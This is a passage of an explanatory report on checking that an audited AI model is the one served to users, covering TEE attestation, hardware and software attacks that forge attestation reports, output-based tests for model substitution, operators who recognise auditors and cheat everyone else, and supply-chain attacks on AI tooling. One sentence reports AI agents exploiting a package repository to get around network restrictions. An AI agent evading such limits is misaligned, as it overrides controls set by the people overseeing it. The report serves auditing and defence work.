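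**Running the audit** takes place in a fresh TEE.

1. The TEE creates a key pair and publishes a report, as before. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and test data.
2. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test program cannot interfere with the attestation. The test program outputs a single overall result, *R*.
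3. The TEE publishes *R* with a report that binds it to the digests of the model and of the audit materials.

**Serving users** repeats the same pattern.

1. Another TEE downloads the earlier reports and includes them in its own, along with a new public key.
2. The developer uploads the model. The TEE hashes it and shuts down if the digest is not the one in the earlier reports.
3. The user checks the TEE's report and sends an encrypted prompt, *p*. The TEE returns the encrypted answer, *x*, and a new report that covers the model's digest, *p*, *x* and *R*.

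This last report ties a specific answer to the audited model, so it supports the next statement on the ladder. The user can keep the report and later use it to show a regulator that a model with a good audit result gave a harmful answer.

The published pseudocode for the audit signs the digests of the model and the tests but leaves out *R*, although the text describes a report that includes it. Without *R* in the signed data, someone could attach a different score to a genuine report, so an implementation should sign *R* too. The paper also omits replay prevention and key rotation but says that a real system would need both.

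A more basic weakness of the preparation step is that it lets a developer audit the quantised model and serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the smaller version as a valid approximation, but the report proves only that the quantised model came from the full one. Sharif cites research in which quantising turned harmless models harmful, so the two can behave very differently. Auditing the version that users get avoids the problem.

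### Measurements from the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and ran it without a GPU. They tested one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights stored at 4-bit precision to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered summarization, multiple-choice questions and toxic requests. For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit model on an ordinary processor and the 16-bit version on a GPU.

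| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the paper's own prices, running the model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining difference comes from not using a GPU. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave.

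The prototype runs at under two tokens a second, which is practical for a small audit but too slow for serving the public. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with a GPU that supports confidential computing, but they did not test this. The model they used has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

Everyone taking part in the prototype also has to trust Amazon, which makes the TEE and runs the data centre. One proposal is to repeat the steps on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can choose which reports to believe. But the weights and test questions would then be in several places, and a breach of any one TEE could leak them.

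### Attacks that need physical access

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly defeated TEEs by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server and its memory modules. The main weakness is in how server chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that until the key changes, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes work out secrets from them. The chips also cannot check whether encrypted data is current, so an attacker may be able to supply an old version.

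Intel says that two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, can reach the SGX keys that sign attestation reports. According to its researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM uses a $50 device that passes all trust checks at start-up and attacks only after someone flips a switch. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data.

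| Attack | What the device does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Reads encrypted traffic to DDR4 memory | Intel SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirects protected addresses in DDR4 memory | Power to read and write SGX memory, and to corrupt or replay SEV-SNP memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Reads encrypted traffic to DDR5 memory | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from inside an SEV-SNP machine |
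| DDRop (2026) | Discards writes to DDR5 memory | Forged TDX reports, and interference with SEV-SNP machines |

TEE.fail and DDRop weaken the auditor's case the most because they let an attacker forge the report itself. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date status, which let them sign a report for any software on any computer. They also presented the NVIDIA report of a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran AI software without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. An operator could do the same to convince an auditor that the approved model was running.

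In the DDRop attack, the attacker starts a virtual machine containing whatever she likes, then overwrites its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then signs the false value, so she doesn't have to steal a key. The parts for the attack device cost $159, not counting assembly or development. Installing it takes minutes, and an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the machine's start-up firmware can do the rest in software.

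### Replies from Intel and AMD

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was not designed to stop attackers with this kind of access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations.

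Intel recommended a stronger memory-integrity setting on newer processors against attacks such as Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this setting would stop a DDRop attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines. It would not stop the attacker from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, which is all a dishonest operator needs to do.

A proper repair requires new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in current chips. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

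The chip makers' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard its building. It is much less helpful to an auditor who suspects the operator, because an operator that owns its servers can physically access them every day. If the AI company rents its servers, it would usually need someone at the cloud provider to help it cheat. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to gain physical access.

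The auditor therefore needs to know where the machine is and who controls it. Intel suggests that owners show which machines are theirs by identifying their certificates during attestation. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter approach, in which users accept only particular processors known to be in secure locations. Some blockchain services are adopting such checks. These checks do not repair the chip, and they require trusting the data centre's owner.

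### Attacks through software

Other attacks need control of the host server but no device. Several broke AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that StackWarp let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine, on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic as it starts up. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked gave full access to protected memory, could forge attestation reports, and worked every time. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes another attack that gives read and write access inside a fully attested machine.

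The Mior attack also forges valid reports. It sends the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the memory protections are never set up. *SKYFALL* presents an attack that leaks data from protected machines through traces left in the processor's cache. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the server's start-up firmware, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page in November 2026.

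AMD treats these flaws as its responsibility and lists firmware for Mior and a processor update for Skyfall, both dated August. Attestation reports cover the firmware, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack an update. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the signing key of AMD's EPYC Milan chips. Someone with that seed should be able to sign a report listing firmware that the machine does not have, and updating the firmware would not make the seed secret again.

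Attestation is therefore much stronger evidence when the threat is a careless engineer, or an intruder without control of the host, than when it is a determined owner of the hardware. It still makes deception harder for the owner, who has to carry out one of these attacks instead of just copying a different file to the server.

### What a genuine report leaves out

Even on sound hardware, a report covers only what the chip measured, directly or through a digest. It does not cover a system prompt that the serving program fetches from a database after start-up, unless the measured code checks that prompt. It also does not cover a safety classifier on another machine, or a router that sends some requests elsewhere before they reach the TEE. The auditor should list every artefact that affects the answers and find out how the report covers each one.

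A report on the initial state also does not show later changes. The recorded measurement stays the same if an attacker uses a bug in the serving program to take control of it, or if memory faults alter the loaded weights.

A matching measurement, like a valid signature, identifies the code but doesn't show that it is any good, so someone still has to read the source code and test the model separately.

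For the auditor in June, the main limits of a report are when it was made and which machine it covers. A fresh report covers one machine on that day, so she cannot use it to establish what users got in April. She needs reports that users or an independent log saved at the time. The operator could also route her requests to the one attested machine and everyone else's to another. This is much harder if users' own software checks the reports and sends nothing until it has a valid one.

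## Checking the served model from its outputs

Users' software can require a hardware report only if the operator offers one. Often the auditor has only an ordinary account on an API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests and receive answers. She cannot inspect the machines behind it, but the answers are evidence of which model wrote them, so she can use them to help check the statement that the loaded model produced the outputs.

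An operator can profit by charging for a large model and serving a cheaper one. It could quantise the weights, bring back an older release, or send only some of the requests to a smaller model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this last method partial substitution. It is the hardest to detect because most answers still come from the right model. Users will also see different answers for more innocent reasons, such as when a provider adds a watermark to its text or gets a sampling setting wrong.

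### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, according to probabilities it computes. Two answers from the same model therefore usually differ, and a single answer proves very little. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a four-step test that compares many answers at once.

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, for example the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles. For each prompt she collects about ten answers from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the API.
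2. She measures the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. She computes *D* = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets). If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, *D* should be close to zero.
4. She shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes *D* each time. If the original *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, she concludes that the API differs from the trusted copy.

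In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of flagging a quantised or watermarked model as different.

In summer 2024 the three researchers tested 31 endpoints (individual model services) at nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. They accepted outputs that matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights, and still flagged 11 endpoints. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

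A test can flag an endpoint even when the provider is honest. Perplexity's sample answers were less varied than the reference answers, which could have resulted from a different sampling setting. The auditor has to find the cause of the change, because the test only shows that there was one.

She also needs a trusted copy of the model to sample from. If the model is secret, she can instead save a large set of its answers when she examines it in March and compare them with the API's answers in June.

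### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers serve the same model with different sampling settings, default system prompts and software. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues showed that such harmless differences make simple output comparisons fail, and recommended hardware attestation instead.

Mei and colleagues, who work at a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, try to separate harmless variation from substitution. They assume that an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few answers that look wrong individually. The auditor runs the claimed model on her own machine and gives each returned answer the score

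*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²)

Here *sₜ* is the surprisal of token *t*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model assigns to it. *Hₜ* is the expected surprisal at that point, and *σₜ*² is the variance of the surprisal. An answer from the claimed model should score near zero. An answer from another model will often contain tokens that the claimed model would rarely produce, so it should score higher.

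The auditor then finds the single temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are) that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, she runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, she finds a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and she uses the highest of these counts as the threshold.

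The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The table gives the test's power when a provider substitutes another model for Qwen3.8-27B on 10% of 200 requests.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, served by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
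| Previous release, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Sibling that uses only part of its network per token | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The top two rows are for the same model served in different ways, so how a company serves a substitute can hide it completely. Even when the developer's version of the previous release produced a quarter of the long answers, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time.

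These results come from simulated audits, in which the researchers mixed real answers from the substitutes with answers they generated from the claimed model. They did not test the method on a provider known to cheat. They also report that two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', had no power to detect 10% substitution once they allowed for honest variation. The researchers adapted both tests themselves, so this is weak evidence about how well the original versions work.

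The test deliberately accepts some models with quantised weights because they are among the legitimate configurations. That suits a customer who only wants to know that she is getting roughly the model she paid for, but it is a serious gap for a safety auditor, since a quantised model can behave differently from the one she tested.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that does not require the weights. The auditor asks the model for random digits or coin flips, which language models produce with characteristic biases, and compares the answers with samples from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes. A small pilot is used to estimate how many requests the auditor will need. When a provider diverted 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. That average covers only pairs of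 models that were easy enough to tell apart in the pilot. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were serving the same model, because of differences in quantisation and low-level software. An auditor looking for fraud would have to investigate many such differences.

*AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests of AI agents can wrongly suggest that an honest provider has substituted the model, when it has only used a different system prompt. It proposes comparing which tools the model calls in set situations, and reports that this method distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested. An auditor could use this test on an agent that sends emails, but she would still need a trusted reference, and a system prompt that tells the agent when to use its tools might also affect the results.

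### Resellers of closed models

Tests on real services have found the most suspicious results among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without saying how they obtain it. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Their fingerprinting program sends prepared questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

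The researchers measured the program's errors on six endpoints they built, three honest and three with a substituted model. The program wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. The substitutions on the real services may have been harder to identify than these three. Some of the 11 mismatches don't look like cost-cutting. For example, one service that advertised GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5. These mismatches could be errors by the program or the result of careless routing.

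A matching fingerprint can be misleading too. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model's fingerprint, yet they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. The resellers may have changed the settings or cut answers short, but the tests cannot establish the cause. The researchers add that a service could have switched models after passing their tests.

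These findings concern resellers and say little about companies that serve their own models.

### Why the same weights can give different text

Running the approved model on the same prompt and comparing digests of the two answers would be simpler, but the digests usually differ even if both machines use identical weights and always choose the most probable token. This happens because rounding errors in the arithmetic can differ between machines.

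When a machine rounds after each addition, the order of addition can change the answer. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A GPU divides long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition depends on the chip and its software. It can also depend on batching, which means processing several users' requests together to save time. The software can split the sums differently when the batch size changes, so the numbers behind one user's answer may depend on how many other people are using the service.

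The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model outputs. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the two answers may have little in common. Comparing the answers' digests would then fail even if the provider is honest.

Deterministic inference removes this variation by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Mei and colleagues get bit-for-bit identical scores from repeated audits by processing one answer at a time with deterministic GPU software. If a provider served users this way, a checker with the same weights, software, type of chip and random seed could compare digests directly. The provider would probably lose some speed, because large services rely on batching and flexible scheduling for efficiency. Determinism would not help an auditor who has only the text, because she still would not know what the model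 should have output.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A checker who cannot expect identical numbers can accept small differences and look for large ones. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model over the finished text and check whether the model would plausibly have produced it. If the weights are secret, someone has to recompute the answer without revealing them, and the provider must not be able to change its claims afterwards. The provider therefore makes a commitment, usually a digest of its data combined with a random number, which fixes the data without revealing them.

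Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use commitments as follows.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model.
2. For each request, the server runs its usual lower-precision copy. Whenever the model makes a choice, such as the next token, the server saves the scores behind it. It sends the user a commitment to these scores along with the answer and the number of tokens billed.
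3. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary user. Once she has an answer, she identifies herself and asks for a proof.
4. A protected program checks the saved scores against the commitment. It then runs the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices as the original run, and reports how far the two sets of scores differ.

Forcing the second run to make the same choices as the first prevents one rounding difference from making the two runs diverge. The token count matters because some providers charge for hidden reasoning, and no test of the visible text can detect an inflated bill for it.

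Saving a score for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 would take too much space. The server can instead save only which tokens scored highest, typically about 20. Guo and colleagues estimate that even the largest open models need about 1 KB per token. A service generating a billion tokens a day would store about a terabyte a day, which it could delete after a deadline for requesting audits.

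The researchers measured the difference between the saved and recomputed probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With Llama-3 70B, honest 16-bit serving produced a difference above 0.1 at 0.017% of the choices. Serving the model at 8-bit precision raised this to 1.7%, and substituting the 8-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 11%. These cases are easy to tell apart over many answers, but a single answer is much less informative. With a strict threshold, checking one answer exposed 8-bit serving only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, and a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time. The researchers extrapolated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 from only a few thousand honest answers, none of which were flagged.

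Saving and committing the scores slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, so the planned 3,000 audits a day would take at least as long as generating 1.2 million answers. That would add little to the workload of a service that answers a billion requests a day, but it would more than double the workload of one that answers a million.

The prototype makes its proofs inside Intel's TDX, although the abstract describes the method as working "without trusted hardware". Researchers with physical access have forged TDX reports, and an operator who can do the same could also forge the proofs. The design would also work with purely mathematical proofs, but these would take much more computation.

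Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats only to save money. They therefore exclude attacks that would cost more than honest service, such as writing an answer with a harmful model and then running the approved model over the same text to record convincing scores. An auditor who is worried about sabotage has to consider these attacks too.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* also relies on a TEE, but its system, AFTUNE, needs much less protected memory. It divides the model's layers into blocks. As the model runs, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the client their digests. The client later picks some blocks at random, and a TEE recomputes only those. Because each block starts from the numbers the previous one produced, correct results for every block would confirm the whole computation. The client can check fine-tuning the same way. The paper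 does not cover attacks on the TEE itself.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose the operator substitutes a fraction *f* of its answers at random, and the auditor checks *n* random answers with a method that always recognises a substitute. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so she catches at least one substitution with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are substituted, 300 checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the service doesn't matter, as long as it answers far more than 300 requests.

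If a check detects a substituted answer only with probability *d*, *f* in the formula becomes *f* × *d*, and the required number of checks rises steeply.

| Share of answers substituted | Chance that a check recognises one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1.3% | about 23,000 |

The last row uses the lowest detection rate that Guo and colleagues measured for 8-bit answers. At that rate, 300 checks would have about a 4% chance of finding anything.

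The plan assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and that each check detects a cheat 1% of the time. It allows up to three flagged answers a day to protect honest providers from false alarms. A dishonest provider then has at least a 30% chance of exceeding the limit on a given day, and less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of staying within it every day for a month. A provider that cheats on only 1% of requests would be much less likely to be caught, but would save only a tenth as much.

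The formula also holds only if the checks are random with respect to whatever determines which model is served. If the operator uses the cheaper model only during busy hours, or only for customers in one country, an auditor who always tests on quiet mornings from another country will never detect it.

### If the provider recognises the auditor

If the operator can tell which requests come from the auditor, it can answer those honestly and cheat everyone else, and the auditor will find nothing however many checks she makes. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently during tests.

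The operator can easily recognise a new account that repeatedly sends the same 25 Wikipedia openings or asks for hundreds of coin flips. Mei and colleagues' test is less conspicuous because it uses ordinary prompts and needs only one answer to each. The operator could also train the cheaper model to imitate the expected one on test questions. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model fooled fingerprinting tests after such training.

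In Guo and colleagues' design, the auditor identifies herself only after the operator has committed to its scores. This protects the request she has just made, but the operator then knows her account, so she needs another one for the next day. It would be better to let ordinary users request proofs for their own past answers, because the operator would then have to treat every customer as a possible auditor. AFTUNE already lets clients choose what to check after the work is done. For tests that need only text, the auditor could collect prompts and answers that real users have saved.

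### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything except that it is true. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and later proves that running the committed model on input *x* gives output *y*. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider or a chip maker. The auditor still needs to know that the commitment is to the model she approved. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that she could sign the commitment.

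To make such a proof, the provider rewrites the model's computation as a very long series of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Steps that do not fit this form, such as replacing negative values with zero, usually need tables of permitted inputs and outputs, according to Scaramuzza and colleagues. Guo and colleagues write that existing systems restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on modern GPUs. The proof therefore covers a whole-number version of the model, and a provider that normally serves a floating-point version would have to switch to it.

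Proofs have become faster but are still very slow. Gao and colleagues cited a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, published in 2026, reports that proving a single token from a 13-billion-parameter language model can take up to 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about five days, and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model today.

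Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits, when a regulator asks about a particular decision. They tested their framework on models for tabular data and a small image model. Proving one disputed decision may well be practical for a bank's credit-scoring model, but it is not practical for a large language model serving the public.

### Proofs that pass and models that fail

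Providers can also use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a property of a secret model, for example that it is accurate or treats groups fairly. Luck and colleagues show that such a certificate can be valid but badly misleading. In one experiment, they certified a model as more than 99% accurate on the auditor's data, but it was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked, and the certified model was the one in use. However, the proof covered only the test examples, which the provider had known before it finalized its model.

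They examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. The judgement on three of the six depends on how people use them, because the papers omit important details but describe tests on public datasets. The remaining three of the nine resisted the attack.

The remedy is to make the provider commit to its model before the provider learns anything about the test data, and to draw that data independently of the model and its training data. The auditor also needs new test data for each audit if the provider learns much about the old set. For example, if the provider has seen the questions from a March audit and has since released a new version of the model, the auditor should not rely on those questions in June. The same precautions apply to ordinary testing without cryptography.

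### What each method needs

| Method | Access to weights | Provider's cooperation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' comparison | None, if the auditor has trusted answers | None | Under $1 per audit |
| Mei and colleagues' scoring | The auditor runs the model | None | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 GPU minutes per 200 answers |
| Recomputation, as in *IMMACULATE* | The provider's protected hardware runs the model | Saves scores for every answer and makes proofs | Up to 1% slower service, and proofs taking 400 to 900 times as long as the answers |
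| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider runs the model | Makes a proof for every answer checked | Up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model |

In June, the auditor has an advantage over most outsiders because the operator has given her a copy of the model files. If the files match her March digest, she can run the approved model herself and score the API's answers for a few dollars at most, without telling the operator. She will also need the system prompt, or she may mistake its effects for those of another model.

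She can also score old answers, whereas attestation covers past use only if somebody saved the reports at the time. If customers kept their prompts and answers from April, she can check whether the approved model plausibly produced those answers. A good result would make wholesale substitution by a very different model unlikely, but it could not rule out a close relative of the approved model or a few substituted answers among thousands. She should get the April answers from the customers, because the operator could have changed its own copies.

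## What every check assumes about the infrastructure

To score the answers from April, the auditor needs the approved model, a scoring program and the packages it depends on. If one of those packages is malicious, she can't rely on the scores. The other methods have similar dependencies. Signatures mean little if somebody has stolen the key, as do attestation reports if somebody can forge them.

The table lists the main parts of the trusted base beneath the checks on artefacts.

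| Part | What must hold | What a failure makes possible | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Only its owner can use it | Signing any file in the owner's name | A signature that the owner has no record of making |
| Identity provider | It confirms an identity only to the right person or automated job | Keyless signatures in someone else's name | An unexpected entry in the public signing log |
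| Build pipeline | It turns the approved source code into a program and adds nothing | A malicious program with a valid signature and provenance | An outsider's rebuild with a different digest |
| Training pipeline | It uses the stated data, code and settings | A poisoned model with a genuine training record | Repeating parts of the training or testing the model, though both can miss it |
| Package mirror | It passes on files unchanged | Altered packages on every machine that uses the mirror | Comparing digests with a list from elsewhere |
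| Administrators | Nobody can change both an artefact and the evidence about it | Replacing a model without leaving a trace | Records outside the administrators' control |
| Verifying program | It reports what it finds | A "pass" for any file | A separately written and installed verifier |
| Hardware | It stores data correctly and keeps its keys secret | Altered weights in memory, or forged attestation reports | Memory error counts for altered weights; a forged report may leave no sign |

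A package mirror is a company's own copy of a public software repository. Mirrors can be attacked too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited the company's internal package repository to get around network restrictions, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

### Malicious software with a valid signature

A publisher usually signs software at the end of the build, so anyone who alters it earlier gets a genuine signature on the altered version. This happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, a US company that makes network-management software. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* (2021) describes a malicious program on the company's build server that waited for a build to start, swapped in an altered source file, and put the original back afterwards. An engineer inspecting the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the result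 and sent it to customers, and it estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them installed it. The attackers had no need to steal a signing key, although CoSAI gives SolarWinds as an example of a leaked one.

In 2026, attackers twice obtained valid provenance for malicious packages. Provenance should make such attacks harder, because it records the source code and the build system as well as the signer.

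On 11 May attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. According to SLSA (2026), a project that grades the security of build systems, an automated job ran an outsider's proposed code with TanStack's own permissions. That code left altered files in a cache, and TanStack's release job later loaded them. Code in those files then took the job's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The resulting provenance named the right repository, job and build system, so a user who checked all three would have accepted it.

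According to several reports, the packages met Level 3 of SLSA's scale. The SLSA project replies that the build system met only Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache, and that no build can reach the key that signs its provenance. The project has an interest in defending its own scale, but these requirements rule out what happened at TanStack. The jobs that published the packages had failed, because a test caught a problem too late. A simpler safeguard, an alert on packages published by failed jobs, could have exposed the attack within minutes.

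Three weeks later, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that at least 32 packages were then published with valid provenance. A better-isolated build system would not have helped, because it would have built the same malicious code.

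The TanStack attack also reached AI companies. A self-spreading program carried it to more than 170 packages, including the official ones that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to one affected developer device and told users to check their private mirrors, caches and base images, where a bad version can remain after the public repository has removed it. SC Media reports that two OpenAI employees' devices were also compromised and that the company replaced certificates as a result.

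### Two attacks on an AI gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program through which companies send requests to many AI providers. It can choose which model answers a request and keep a log of the exchange, so a malicious version could interfere with both. The attackers who compromised it twice in 2026 mainly wanted passwords and keys.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran a security scanner called Trivy and always installed the newest version without checking its digest, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. In March, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, the pipeline ran it, and the attackers used a stolen token to release malicious versions of LiteLLM. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked those versions.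 It estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. Users of the official container image were not affected because LiteLLM had fixed the version of every package in it, according to its *Security Update*.

The company then rebuilt its release process, adding isolated test environments, separate repositories for testing and release, short-lived credentials and signed images (Dholakia, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*). But attackers released another malicious version on 21 October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a master key that the company had accidentally made public in May. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

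1. Staff noticed the leaked key in May and marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the company's platform for running AI agents. There the attacker found a GitHub token with all the permissions of one of the organisation's owners.
3. With the owner's token, the attacker stole the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October the attacker overrode the protection on the release code and pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository.
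5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM normally required release approval to come from an account locked to a device in the office. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule to release fixes faster and let any two engineers start and approve a release.

LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The company replaced its signing key two days later and moved to keyless signing in November. Neither change would have stopped this attack, because the hijacked pipeline could sign by whatever method it normally used. Checking the build records might have stopped it. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), they named the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm.

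Users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. PyPI recommends ignoring releases less than about three days old and recording every package's digest so that no new file is installed unnoticed. Outsiders caught both malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, so a three-day delay would have avoided them. But a delay also holds back urgent fixes unless someone makes an exception, and three days would not have been enough to avoid the altered SolarWinds software, which went undetected for months.

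The auditor's laptop needs the same care. In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents, the second after the repository had blocked the first. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. A month earlier, a similar attack targeted a package from Tensorlake, which sells isolated environments for running AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the malicious code ran during installation, so it ran outside Tensorlake's protections. Malware of this kind could steal the auditor's signing key and passwords.

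### A lost key and missing logs

LiteLLM could reconstruct how it lost its key, but Microsoft could not after a more serious theft. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group which the US government links to China, broke into email accounts by forging login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. Microsoft had created the key to sign tokens for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, its systems also accepted tokens signed with it for business and government email.

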